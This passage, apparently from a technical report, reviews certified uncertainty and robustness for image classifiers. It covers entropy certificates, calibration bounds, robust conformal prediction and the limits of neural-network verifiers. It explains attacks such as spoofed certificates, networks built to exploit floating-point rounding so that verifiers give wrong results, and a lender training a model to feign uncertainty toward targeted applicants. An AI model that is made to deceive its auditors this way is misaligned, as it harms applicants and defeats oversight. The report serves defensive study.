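| TRADES-AWP | 55.85 | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT, the method of Sournac and colleagues | 55.38 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

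The methods with AWP in their names also alter the network's weights during training. TRADES and IKL-AT penalize differences between the predictions for an image and for its altered version. All three alternatives to AT in the middle rows are more accurate than AT under attack but worse at ranking their errors.

Sournac and colleagues base their argument on averages over unaltered and attacked images and all four kinds of image variation. IKL-AT had a higher average accuracy than AT (69.90% against 68.05%) but a worse average AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). The AUGRC difference is small, and IKL-AT had the worse AUGRC in only two of the four settings. The excess supports their conclusion more strongly, because under attack it was larger for IKL-AT in all four settings.

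Uncertainty still partly separates right answers from wrong ones under attack, contrary to their statement that it no longer does. In the table, IKL-AT has an AUGRC of 11.27, far below the 21.9 that a random ranking would have given. The damage is greater for systems that tolerate few errors. With another kind of image variation, at a selective risk of 5%, TRADES-AWP could answer only 26% of attacked images and IKL-AT 23%, while perfect rankings at the same accuracies would have allowed 55% and 58%. AutoAttack searches for wrong labels rather than confident ones, so an attacker who wanted both might do more harm.

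EV-AT trains the network to keep its evidence for each class stable when an image is altered. For each class c, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence, and adding 1 gives α_c. Dividing each α_c by the sum over all classes gives the class probabilities, and their entropy is the uncertainty score. During training, an attack searches for the altered image that most changes the values of ln α_c, and the network learns to reduce that change. This limits changes in both the probabilities and the total evidence.

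Averaged over the four settings, EV-AT had the best accuracy (71.84%) and the best AUGRC (6.52, where lower is better) of the methods compared. Comparing ln α_c matters more than the special attack. In one setting, Sournac and colleagues found that comparing α_c directly raised AUGRC from 6.67 to 10.26, while training with an ordinary attack on the label lowered it slightly, to 6.38.

EV-AT provides no certificate, because both its training and its tests rely on attacks that may miss the worst-case input. However, Sournac and colleagues prove that small changes in the values of ln α_c cause only small changes in entropy. With ten classes, if none of these values changes by more than 0.05, at most 5% of the probability can shift between classes, and the entropy can change by at most 0.31 nats. If a verifier proved the 0.05 limit over a whole perturbation set, upper and lower bounds on the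 entropy would follow.

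## Does bounded entropy make the stated uncertainty correct?

Bounded entropy does not make the stated uncertainty correct. An entropy certificate compares a network's output at one input with its outputs at nearby inputs, and the proof uses no labels. Two constructions show that the entropy can be bounded while the stated uncertainty is wrong.

The network described earlier, which gives every digit a probability of 0.1, has a lower bound on entropy of 2.303 nats. This is the highest possible bound for ten classes, yet the network can't tell digits apart.

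The other construction starts from a good network and divides all its logits by a large constant. The largest logit stays the largest, so no label changes, but the entropy rises. If s is the number that multiplies the logits, then

dH/ds = −s × (variance of the logits)

where the variance weights each class by its probability. A variance can't be negative, so shrinking the logits never lowers the entropy at any point, and the minimum over a perturbation set can't fall either. If an input's logits all lie within w of each other, their variance is at most w²/4. Adding up the slope from s = 0 to s = 1 then puts the entropy within w²/8 of its maximum. Suppose a ten-class network's logits never differ by more than 50. After division by 500, its certified minimum entropy is 2.301 nats for every possible image. Multiplying the logits by a large constant does the reverse and makes upper bounds look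 better.

Neither change adds any knowledge about any image, as comparing the bound with a threshold shows. Suppose a two-class system answers when its logits differ by at least 1.39, which corresponds to an entropy of at most 0.50 nats. A verifier proves that the logits of an unfamiliar input never differ by more than 2. The certified minimum entropy is then 0.37 nats, which is too low to guarantee that the system flags the input. Dividing the logits by 10 raises the certified minimum to 0.688 nats. But to keep answering the same familiar inputs, the engineer must raise the entropy threshold to 0.691 nats, so the certificate still doesn't guarantee that the system flags the unfamiliar input.

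A bound is therefore meaningful only when compared with a threshold that the engineer has set for the final network using labelled data. With more than two classes, rescaling the logits can also change which of two inputs has the higher entropy, so the engineer has to measure the error rate again. Engineers often divide logits by a constant to improve calibration, a method called temperature scaling, but they use labels to choose the constant.

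### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Even a sensible entropy value doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain, because entropy combines noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) with uncertainty about the model itself (epistemic uncertainty). *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes that only epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle. The usual way to reduce it is to add training data.

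The usual way to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to ignorance requires several networks. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, the noise part is the average of their individual entropies, and the ignorance part is the difference. The earlier comparison of averages over noisy copies used the same identity, with copies of the input in place of networks.

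| Predictions of two networks | Total (nats) | Noise (nats) | Ignorance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 0.5 to "4" and 0.5 to "9" | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One is certain of "4", the other of "9" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

A certificate that total entropy stays above 0.6 nats doesn't show how much of that entropy comes from noise and how much from ignorance. With a single network, the ignorance part is always zero, so this split can't separate the two. Certifying ignorance in an ensemble would require a lower bound on the total and an upper bound on the noise part. For example, if the total is at least 1.2 nats and the noise part is at most 0.5, the ignorance part is at least 0.7.

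*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard for selective prediction, OOD detection and choosing which examples to label next. Critics doubt that its noise and ignorance parts actually measure noise and ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several properties that the ignorance part lacks, including being largest under complete ignorance. Suppose a two-class ensemble's predictions are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, as if any answer were possible. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats and the noise part is 0.5, which leaves only 0.193 for ignorance. The ignorance part is higher, at 0.693, for an ensemble whose members are certain but split evenly between the classes.

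The paper favors measuring ignorance by the variance of each class's probability across the networks, and reports that this avoids the violations. It doesn't seem to avoid this one, because the even spread has a variance of 0.083 and the ensemble whose members are each certain but disagree has a variance of 0.25.

The same paper also reports experiments in which existing estimators of ignorance become almost random once the data contain appreciable noise. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the usual measure has drawbacks but keeps it because of its conceptual basis and its practical success in detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs.

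*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the trouble comes from using few networks. Suppose there are two classes and five networks, four of which are certain of "4" while the fifth gives "9" a probability of 0.1. The total uncertainty is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 counts as noise and 0.033 as ignorance. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two classes, no other five predictions with this total have a larger ignorance part. With fifty networks, the total would be the same if 49 were certain of "4" and one were certain of "9", but all of it would count as ignorance. Uncertainty can therefore be labelled "mostly noise" because the ensemble is small.

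Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this restricted region. Christensen and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 41 million parameters on digits and small photographs, leaving out three classes as unfamiliar data. In the largest networks, ignorance made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty. The noise part often detected the missing classes better than the ignorance part, contrary to what the names suggest. Adding networks raised the share that counted as ignorance.

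*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that if a model is higher-order calibrated, the noise estimate in the split equals the true noise, averaged over the inputs that the model treats alike. One label per input isn't enough to check for higher-order calibration. If half the digit images in a group are labeled "4" and half "9", every image may be ambiguous, or half may be clear 4s and half clear 9s. Several independent labels for each image would distinguish these cases.

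### Certifying calibration

Calibration brings the truth into the guarantee. Written as a formula, the calibration error from the earlier attack results is

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where the sum runs over bins of predictions with similar confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. In the version that Emde and colleagues use, it is

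Brier score = average of (c − z)²

where z is the confidence, and c is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Emde and colleagues ask how bad these scores could become if an attacker altered every input. They assume each input has two certificates, one proving that the attack can't change the predicted label and one keeping the confidence between l and u. The worst Brier score then has a closed form. Since the attacker can't change which predictions are right, the score is worst when the confidence is l for every right prediction and u for every wrong one.

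Suppose there are three predictions:

- a right one with confidence 0.9 and a certified range of 0.7 to 0.95;
- a right one with confidence 0.8 and a range of 0.6 to 0.9;
- a wrong one with confidence 0.6 and a range of 0.5 to 0.8.

The worst Brier score is (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.8²)/3, or 0.297, compared with 0.137 before the attack. If the ranges are valid, no attack within the stated distance can raise the score above 0.297.

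Calibration error is harder because positive and negative gaps in the same bin can cancel. The table compares putting all three predictions in one bin with splitting them into two bins at 0.75.

| Confidences | Brier score | Calibration error, one bin | Calibration error, two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Worst for the Brier score: 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.297 | 0.033 | 0.500 |
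| All at their upper limits: 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

With one bin, the attack that most harms the Brier score lowers the calibration error. Raising every confidence increases the calibration error most. With two bins, the attacker can increase it more by moving the correct predictions into the lower bin and the wrong one into the upper bin, so that their errors don't cancel.

Emde and colleagues therefore write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each prediction and each bin, a yes-or-no variable records whether the prediction goes into that bin, and another variable sets the confidence it would have there. Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the bin and the certified range. The program maximizes the calibration error.

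There could be up to 15²⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign 2,000 predictions to 15 bins, too many to check one by one. Emde and colleagues use a solver called ADMM, which adjusts the variables in turn and penalizes broken constraints. ADMM is proven to converge on convex problems, but this problem isn't convex, so the solver may stop before it reaches the maximum. An attacker might then achieve a higher calibration error than the solver returns, which is why Emde and colleagues call their result approximate. To reduce this risk, they run the solver with 16 different settings and report the largest value.

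Calibration error can't exceed the average size of the individual gaps, because gaps that cancel within a bin only reduce it. This average gives an upper limit that is easy to compute but can be loose. In the example, the largest possible gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, so the limit is 0.5. This equals the real maximum with two bins but is more than twice the real maximum with one.

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks with randomized smoothing. Emde and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with further training against inputs chosen to damage calibration. Brier scores are multiplied by 100.

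| ℓ₂ distance | Certified accuracy (%) | Worst calibration error found, standard (%) | Worst calibration error found, further training (%) | Certified Brier score, standard | Certified Brier score, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.90 | 10.06 | 8.70 | 8.82 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.83 | 27.22 | 10.94 | 10.73 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.30 | 42.16 | 28.88 | 20.94 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.36 | 47.08 | 36.25 | 24.87 |

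The further training helps most at larger distances, though on ImageNet it changed results by only 1 to 2%. Errors near 50% give little assurance, since a model that always reported 0.5 confidence could never do worse. The scores also leave out every input whose label the certificate can't guarantee will stay the same, and those are the inputs an attacker would try first. The Brier bound could include them by counting the larger of u² and (1 − l)² for each.

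The useless uniform network also does well on these measures. If the ten classes are equally common, it is right 10% of the time with a confidence of 0.1, so its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score, on the table's scale, is 9.0 at every distance, which is better than both columns in every row but the first. This version of the score uses only the top class, so a model that is usually wrong can still score well if its confidence is low. Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only models whose certified accuracy is close to the best. Another solution is to use the full Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all classes. On the same scale, the uniform network then scores 90 and a perfect one scores zero.

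### A certificate that relies on the gradient

A newer method avoids both smoothing and retraining. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration error of each confidence bin separately, for medical image classifiers. For changes of up to R in ℓ₂ distance, their limit on a bin's error is the sum of three terms:

error on unaltered data + allowance for sampling + L × R

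L is meant to be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that confidence never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Fillioux and colleagues estimate it by computing the gradient of the confidence at each input in the bin and taking the largest value. They call this an approximation, and it is a significant one, because L has to bound the slope everywhere in the perturbation set and the gradients give the slope only at the inputs themselves.

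The difference is greatest for confident predictions, where the softmax is nearly flat. Suppose the gap between two logits is 10 and can shrink by 100 per unit of distance. A move of 0.1 can then close the gap and lower the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0045, so the estimated change is less than 0.0005. Taking the largest gradient in the bin helps if the bin also contains an input on the steep part of the curve, but nothing guarantees that it does.

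The sampling term is also a problem, because Fillioux and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far an attack can move a bin's accuracy. The inequality limits the difference between a sample's average and the true average of the same distribution. With 200 images in a bin, it allows a difference of about 0.096, but an attack that flips every correct label in the bin lowers the accuracy to zero. In bins with confidence above 0.5, a valid limit on confidence would rule out such flips, since two classes must tie before the label can change, but the proof for those bins then depends on L again.

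The experiments covered 11 medical datasets, four networks, random noise and four attacks, with R = 0.1. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images, CalCErt's bounds held for 90 to 99% of bins with vision transformers. Two simpler methods used the error measured on altered images as the bound, and their bounds held for less than half of bins. CalCErt is clearly the best of the three at estimating how bad calibration may get. But its bounds were loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured error. The method's sampling allowance also permits failures in only 5% of bins, and under three of the attacks the bounds for the two smaller transformers failed in 9 to 10%.

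On three datasets where the test images differed from the training images, the bounds held for far fewer bins. For a ResNet-18, they held for 57% of bins under random noise and 23% under two of the attacks. No certificate based on data like the training images covers such a shift, but the result matters for a hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere.

### Sets that contain the right label

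Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated, and a large set signals doubt much as high entropy does. The common "split" version has three steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its true label.
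2. Choose the permitted error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q, meaning every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose nine examples have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.55, and each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.45. A digit with a probability of 0.97 for "4" gets the set {4}. A digit with 0.48 for "4" and 0.46 for "9" gets {4, 9}.

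If the new example comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It is therefore among the lowest eight with probability at least 80%, in which case the set contains the true label. Formally, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Neither opening construction can make this method's results misleading. The uniform network gives every label a score of 0.9, so every set contains all ten digits, which at least makes it obvious that the network is useless. Dividing the logits of a two-class network by a constant changes the scores and q together, so every set stays the same.

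The 80% coverage is an average over inputs and possible calibration samples. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage once the calibration sample is fixed. With nine calibration examples, coverage has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around 80%. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points.

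A bigger sample doesn't change the fact that coverage is averaged over inputs. Suppose 90% of patients have scans that are easy to read and 10% have a rare condition. A method that always covers the easy scans and never covers the rare ones still meets a 90% coverage guarantee.

### Why coverage for each input is out of reach

A doctor would prefer a guarantee for the individual patient, but Barber and colleagues proved in 2019 that no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guarantees a digit classifier 90% coverage at every input, whatever the relation between images and labels. If exact images almost never repeat, the calibration sample contains no copy of the new image. Changing that image's true label from "4" to "9" would then leave the calibration data unchanged, so the method would behave the same way.

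But the guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the set must include "4" with a probability of at least 90%, and the same is true of "9" and the other eight digits. The average set then has at least nine labels, and a user learns almost nothing from it.

If a hospital can name the groups that matter in advance and has enough labelled scans from each, it can run the three steps separately for each group. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, but not for each individual patient.

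### Enlarging the sets to survive an attack

An attacker who alters the new input but not the calibration examples breaks exchangeability. As *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts, Gendler and colleagues showed that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage under such attacks, and proposed a robust version based on randomized smoothing.

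Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, instead use a neural-network verifier and offer two ways to enlarge the sets. One runs the verifier when an input arrives, to compute an upper limit on each label's probability over all points within ε of the received image. The enlarged set includes every label whose upper limit reaches 1 − q. The unaltered image is one of those points, so the enlarged set contains every label in the unaltered image's ordinary set. In the nine-example case, suppose an altered image has probabilities of 0.60 for "4" and 0.36 for "9", with upper limits of 0.75 and 0.52. Its ordinary set is {4} and its enlarged set is {4, 9}.

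The other method runs the verifier during calibration to find the worst score that each calibration example could have after an attack, then computes q from those scores. If q rises from 0.55 to 0.70, the cut-off falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so the set again includes "9". The engineer doesn't have to run the verifier on new inputs, but has to recalibrate to change ε.

The table gives results for a target of 90% on images that had actually been attacked. The ℓ₂ distance was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The smoothing method corrects Gendler and colleagues' version and adds a score adjustment.

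| Method | CIFAR-10: coverage (%), labels per set | CIFAR-100: coverage (%), labels per set | TinyImageNet: coverage (%), labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8, 1.7 | 89.0, 6.7 | 88.6, 38.2 |
| Smoothing, corrected and adjusted | 98.3, 8.4 | 92.5, 26.4 | 93.1, 90.6 |
| Verifier, when the input arrives | 98.6, 4.5 | 97.1, 22.5 | 95.8, 72.5 |
| Verifier, in advance | 99.5, 5.0 | 98.3, 23.7 | 96.5, 77.8 |

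The original smoothing method did not account for the error from finite sampling. When only this was corrected, its sets contained every label on all three datasets. The verifier did much better, but the increase in set size still looks large for the loss of coverage it prevented here. The attack lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by only one or two points, while restoring the guarantee roughly doubled or tripled the size of the sets. Coverage well above 90% also suggests that the bounds are loose, the attack is weak, or both.

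Verifiers don't scale well to large networks. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) build networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. Unlike the gradient in CalCErt, this limit holds everywhere, so one multiplication gives the largest possible change in a score. On ImageNet, with a distance of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, their prediction sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels and had 97.4% coverage. CAS, a smoothing method, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 0.012, though they tested it on only 500 images.

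Massena and colleagues also offer a way to keep the small ordinary sets and measure how far their coverage could fall. On a separate labelled sample, they compute the share of examples whose true label stays in the set under every allowed change. With an allowance for sampling error, this share is a lower limit on coverage under attack for all distances at once. The sample must be separate because q already depends on the calibration examples. They found that two earlier proofs did not account for this dependence.

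Later smoothing methods need less computation. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) include a label if its probability is above a cut-off, chosen on calibration data, for at least 60% of the noisy copies. For noise of 0.5 and changes of up to 0.25, the shift bound from randomized smoothing implies that an attack could reduce that 60% to no less than 40%, so the robust sets include every label that reaches 40%. This needs one calculation for the whole system and about 150 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods often used 10,000. At a distance of 0.02, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report sets half as large as those of Jeary and colleagues.

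Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the number of copies to one. They add noise once to each calibration example and each new input, and calibrate for higher coverage than they need. With the same noise and distance, calibrating for 96.3% coverage guarantees 90% under attack. Processing 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for a method that used 128 copies and produced sets of similar size. The guarantee is an average over both the noise and the inputs, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. The same image can also get a noticeably different set on each run.

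They also warn against judging these methods by average set size. A method that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest averages about 500 labels. A method that always returns 100 labels has a much lower average, but its sets are never small enough to use.

The same reasoning can reduce the computation needed for label certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the full smoothing certificate with a quick test and uses calibration data to limit false approvals, which are altered inputs that pass the test although their label has changed. On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of images with one run of the network per image, while the full certificate approved 70% with 1,950 runs per image. False approvals were 2.3%, within the permitted 5%. That limit applies to the average over future inputs, not to each class or group,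 so the false approvals could all fall on the same kind of image.

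## Do the guarantees hold for systems in use?

For most deployed systems, the guarantees would cover only a small part of what can go wrong. A certificate applies to one network and a precisely defined set of changed inputs. Most certified networks are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and everyday changes to an input are often too large for the certified set.

### Small changes and real ones

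If a certificate covers changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 changes each pixel by about three times that limit. For a 32-by-32 colour photograph, which has 3,072 values, the same brightening is an ℓ₂ distance of 5.5, while the smoothing results described earlier cover distances only up to about 1. If the camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, pixels along a sharp edge can change from black to white. A sticker can change every pixel it covers by up to 1.

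An engineer can instead describe one kind of change with a few numbers and certify the classifier against that change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples from an annual contest for verification programs. The table gives the best results, and "refuted" means that a verifier found a counterexample. All three examples concern the predicted label, not entropy.

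| Type of change | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny camera movements in a room | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Slanting of handwritten digits | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Rewording of sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The camera movements are shifts of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of the order of 0.00025 degrees. A robot that rolls forward one centimetre moves its camera about a thousand times as far. The slanted digit images come from a generative model, so the proof covers only slants that this model can generate.

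The sentence problems start from questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and the certificate covers the smallest box that contains those lists. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may match no real sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may not give a usable attack.

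Stickers are easier to handle because they change only part of the image. Levine and Feizi showed in 2020 how to certify labels by classifying many narrow bands of an image separately and counting the votes. The same method works for mean entropy. Suppose a classifier processes 32 overlapping bands, each four pixels wide, with one starting at every column and wrapping around the edge. A sticker five pixels wide touches at most eight of them. If the mean entropy over the bands is 80% of the maximum, the sticker cannot lower it below 55%, whatever is printed on it. The drawback is that the classifier never processes the whole image at once.

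Fog and a new brand of scanner have no such simple description, but they can still have a large effect on a guarantee. For the selective classifier discussed earlier, 700 of 1,000 test inputs were certified to get the correct answer and 40 might get a wrong one, which limited the selective risk to 5.4%. If a fifth of future inputs come from a new scanner and the verifier cannot rule out a wrong answer for any of them, 560 inputs per 1,000 are certified correct and 232 might get a wrong answer, so the limit rises to 29.3%. Even this calculation requires knowing what share of inputs will come from the new scanner.

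### How large a network can be verified?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The winning program, αβ-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16. Some of these allowed changes to all 150,528 input values, and others to only a single pixel. Across the main track, αβ-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. For changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, αβ-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200. That may be a real advance, but the test is poor at catching false proofs because its designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample.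 ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

Computing time also limits verification. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran αβ-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, which used about 35 days of computing in total.

Randomized smoothing avoids this limit on network size but requires running the network many times. It samples noisy copies of an image to test whether the network's output has high entropy on most of them. Even if the output has high entropy on every sampled copy, 1,000 copies can certify this with 99.9% confidence only for changes to the image of up to 2.46σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Using 100,000 copies extends that distance by only about half, to 3.81σ.

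### What certified training costs

Networks that are easy to verify are usually less accurate. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured this difference in pairs of networks with the same design. They trained a "teacher" on attacked images, then trained a "student" to match the teacher's probabilities, with an extra penalty based on interval bounds to make the student certifiable.

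| Images and largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Student's certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

The first two columns show results for unaltered images. The verifier could not certify the teachers on any of the first ten images tested, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

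In the third row, the student's predictions were correct and stayed correct under attack for only 36.69% of the images. A certified selective classifier using this student therefore could not guarantee correct answers throughout the perturbation set for more than about 37% of the images, whatever its entropy threshold.

Results are weaker on harder tasks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 28.62% accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy on 64-by-64 ImageNet images, for changes of up to 1/255. Few companies would deploy such a classifier, although it improves on the same method without a teacher, which reached 26.41% and 13.56%.

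### Does the result depend on luck?

A number called a seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as its starting weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy was almost identical, averaging 99.468% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao ran αβ-CROWN on 100 images per network. For changes of up to 0.007, the share of images certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points.

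Chance differences on individual images can't explain a spread that wide. If the ten networks were equally robust overall, a test on 100 images would give a standard deviation of at most about five points. But the same calculation weakens the paper's second result, on photographs of Mars's surface that may show frost. The standard deviation there was 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of change tested, which is close to what chance alone could produce. It reached 11.8 points only at the largest size.

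Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which is 9.85 points, and conclude that many such improvements are unconvincing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many methods in this field train for certification. De Palma repeated the training of a certifiable CIFAR-10 network six times and reports a certified accuracy of 64.43% ± 0.24 points at 95% confidence, which implies a standard deviation between runs of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Seeds seem to matter most for networks not trained for certification.

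Le and Cao warn that if an engineer trains ten networks from different random seeds and keeps the best one, its advantage may not carry over to new data. When they split their 100 images into two halves, the number certified in one half correlated strongly with the number in the other for digits (at least 0.96) but sometimes weakly for Mars (as low as 0.31). Choosing the best network is still reasonable if the engineer measures it again on fresh inputs. A network's certificates don't transfer to a retrained version, so a system has to be verified again each time it is retrained.

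The figure also depends on the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) describes a digit classifier for which a fast, loose method certified 14% of inputs and a slow, tight one certified 22%. Running the slow method only on inputs the fast one could not certify raised the share to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The slow method should have certified everything the fast one did, but on some inputs it never reached a solution. Attacks showed that at most 48% of inputs could be robust, so either method alone may have greatly understated the network's robustness.

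### Errors in the arithmetic

Verifiers usually model networks with exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Suppose a network multiplies this result by 20 and adds it to one of ten otherwise equal logits. The output entropy is then 2.303 nats on a machine that adds the 1 first and almost zero on a machine that subtracts first.

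Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks, including interval methods that allow for rounding in their own calculations. Such methods bound the network's exact output, but the user receives output rounded by a particular machine.

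*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantees, and suggested either modelling the rounding exactly or using networks that compute with whole numbers. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark that Manino and colleagues designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

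Unintended rounding error usually has little effect on entropy. If each of ten logits is off by at most 0.0001, the entropy changes by less than 0.0002 nats, so a small gap between the certified bound and the threshold is enough to absorb the error. That gap does not protect against a supplier who builds a network to exploit rounding.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or reported that a counterexample existed without supplying a valid one. The winner had one such case and the fourth-placed program had 94.

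Preprocessing can also break the guarantee. If a system divides each pixel's brightness by 0.25 before classifying the image, and the verifier allows changes of 0.01 after that step, the certificate covers changes of only 0.0025 in the original brightness. Shrinking an image can be worse. If software reduces a million-pixel image to 28 by 28 by keeping one pixel from each block, an attacker who controls those 784 pixels controls the classifier's entire input. They make up less than 0.1% of the original, so a person might not notice the change.

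### True certificates for wrong answers

An attacker can also go outside the perturbation set and obtain a valid certificate there. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes changes to an image that are large in norm but hard to see. The certified classifier gives the altered image the wrong label and a strong certificate. The paper calls this certificate "spoofed", although it is correct, because every image close to the altered one gets the same wrong label.

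An upper entropy bound has the same weakness. Suppose someone edits a picture of a shoe until a digit classifier is confident that it is a 7 and stays confident under every small change to the picture. The system can then correctly certify that the entropy stays below 0.1 nats. A user who reads the certificate as a sign of quality would trust the answer more.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the related point that certificates can't distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, since both can be certified. A published radius even helps an attacker, who can skip searching within that distance. The paper's attack uses this information and finds the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks. Operators can reduce the risk by not showing users the radius for each input.

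### When the provider wants the model to be unsure

All the problems so far involve a provider that wants the model to work. The dishonest lender described earlier does not want its model to work for some applicants, so it trains the model to be unsure about them while still labelling them correctly.

Rabanser proposes to detect this by combining a calibration audit with cryptography. The audit can reveal artificial doubt because the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. Suppose a two-class model gives the targeted applicants a confidence of 0.505 but labels 90% of them correctly. Among predictions with confidence near 0.5, accuracy then exceeds confidence by almost 40 percentage points.

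The lender won't want to publish its model, and it could show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. The proposed check, called Confidential Guardian, deals with both problems through zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. In outline:

1. The lender commits to its model's weights, which fixes them without disclosing them.
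2. An auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the lender proves how well calibrated the committed model is on them.
3. When an applicant gets a decision, the lender proves that the reported confidence came from the same model.

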